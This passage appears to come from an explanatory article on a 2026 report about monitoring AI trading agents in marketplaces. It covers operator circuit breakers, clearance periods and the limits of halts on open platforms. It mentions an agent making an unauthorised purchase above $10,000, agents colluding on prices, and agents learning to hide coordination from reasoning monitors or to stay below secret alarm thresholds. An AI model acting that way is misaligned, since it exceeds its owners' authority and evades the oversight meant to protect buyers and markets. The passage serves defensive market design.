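The operator sees every price and order on its platform, so it can detect patterns that no single participant can. The 2026 report recommends that operators look for synchronised price changes and for large groups of buying agents switching sellers at once. It advises them to respond in steps, first slowing the agents down and then pausing them. It also recommends a clearance period in which either company can cancel a deal before it becomes final. That would have stopped the unauthorised purchase above $10,000 if someone at the buyer had noticed it in time.

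Synchronised prices alone are weak evidence of collusion. When crude oil prices rise, petrol stations raise their prices at about the same time, with or without pricing software. The operator could compare price changes with changes in cost, but sellers may not want to reveal their costs. Reid and colleagues also propose reading agents' written reasoning for signs of coordination. They warn that training agents to avoid such signs could teach them to coordinate less visibly.

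One recommendation for circuit breakers that protect a shared resource is to keep the trigger secret, so that agents don't learn to stay just below it. US stock markets publish their thresholds, which lets traders plan and test for a halt. A marketplace could combine the two by publishing a hard price limit and keeping the details of its alarms private.

An operator that earns a percentage of each sale may gain from high prices as long as customers keep buying, so it has more reason to stop a price of $23.7 million than a price 15% above the competitive level. Mandatory rules are more important for high prices than for runaways. A runaway can hurt both companies, so both have a reason to join a test voluntarily, but sellers that profit from high prices have no such reason.

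In open environments there is no operator to pause trading. Reid and colleagues write that a halt would have to work across many platforms, and that no organisation has brought the platforms' operators together to arrange one. They add that it is unclear whether an operator would have legal protection if it stopped everyone's agents.

Limits on individual counterparties are also weaker there, because one owner can appear under many names. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could find only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents. A manufacturer that allowed its agent to spend $5,000 with any unknown seller could lose that amount many times over to one owner posing as many sellers. A cap on total spending still limits the loss, and the manufacturer can set it without anyone else's cooperation.
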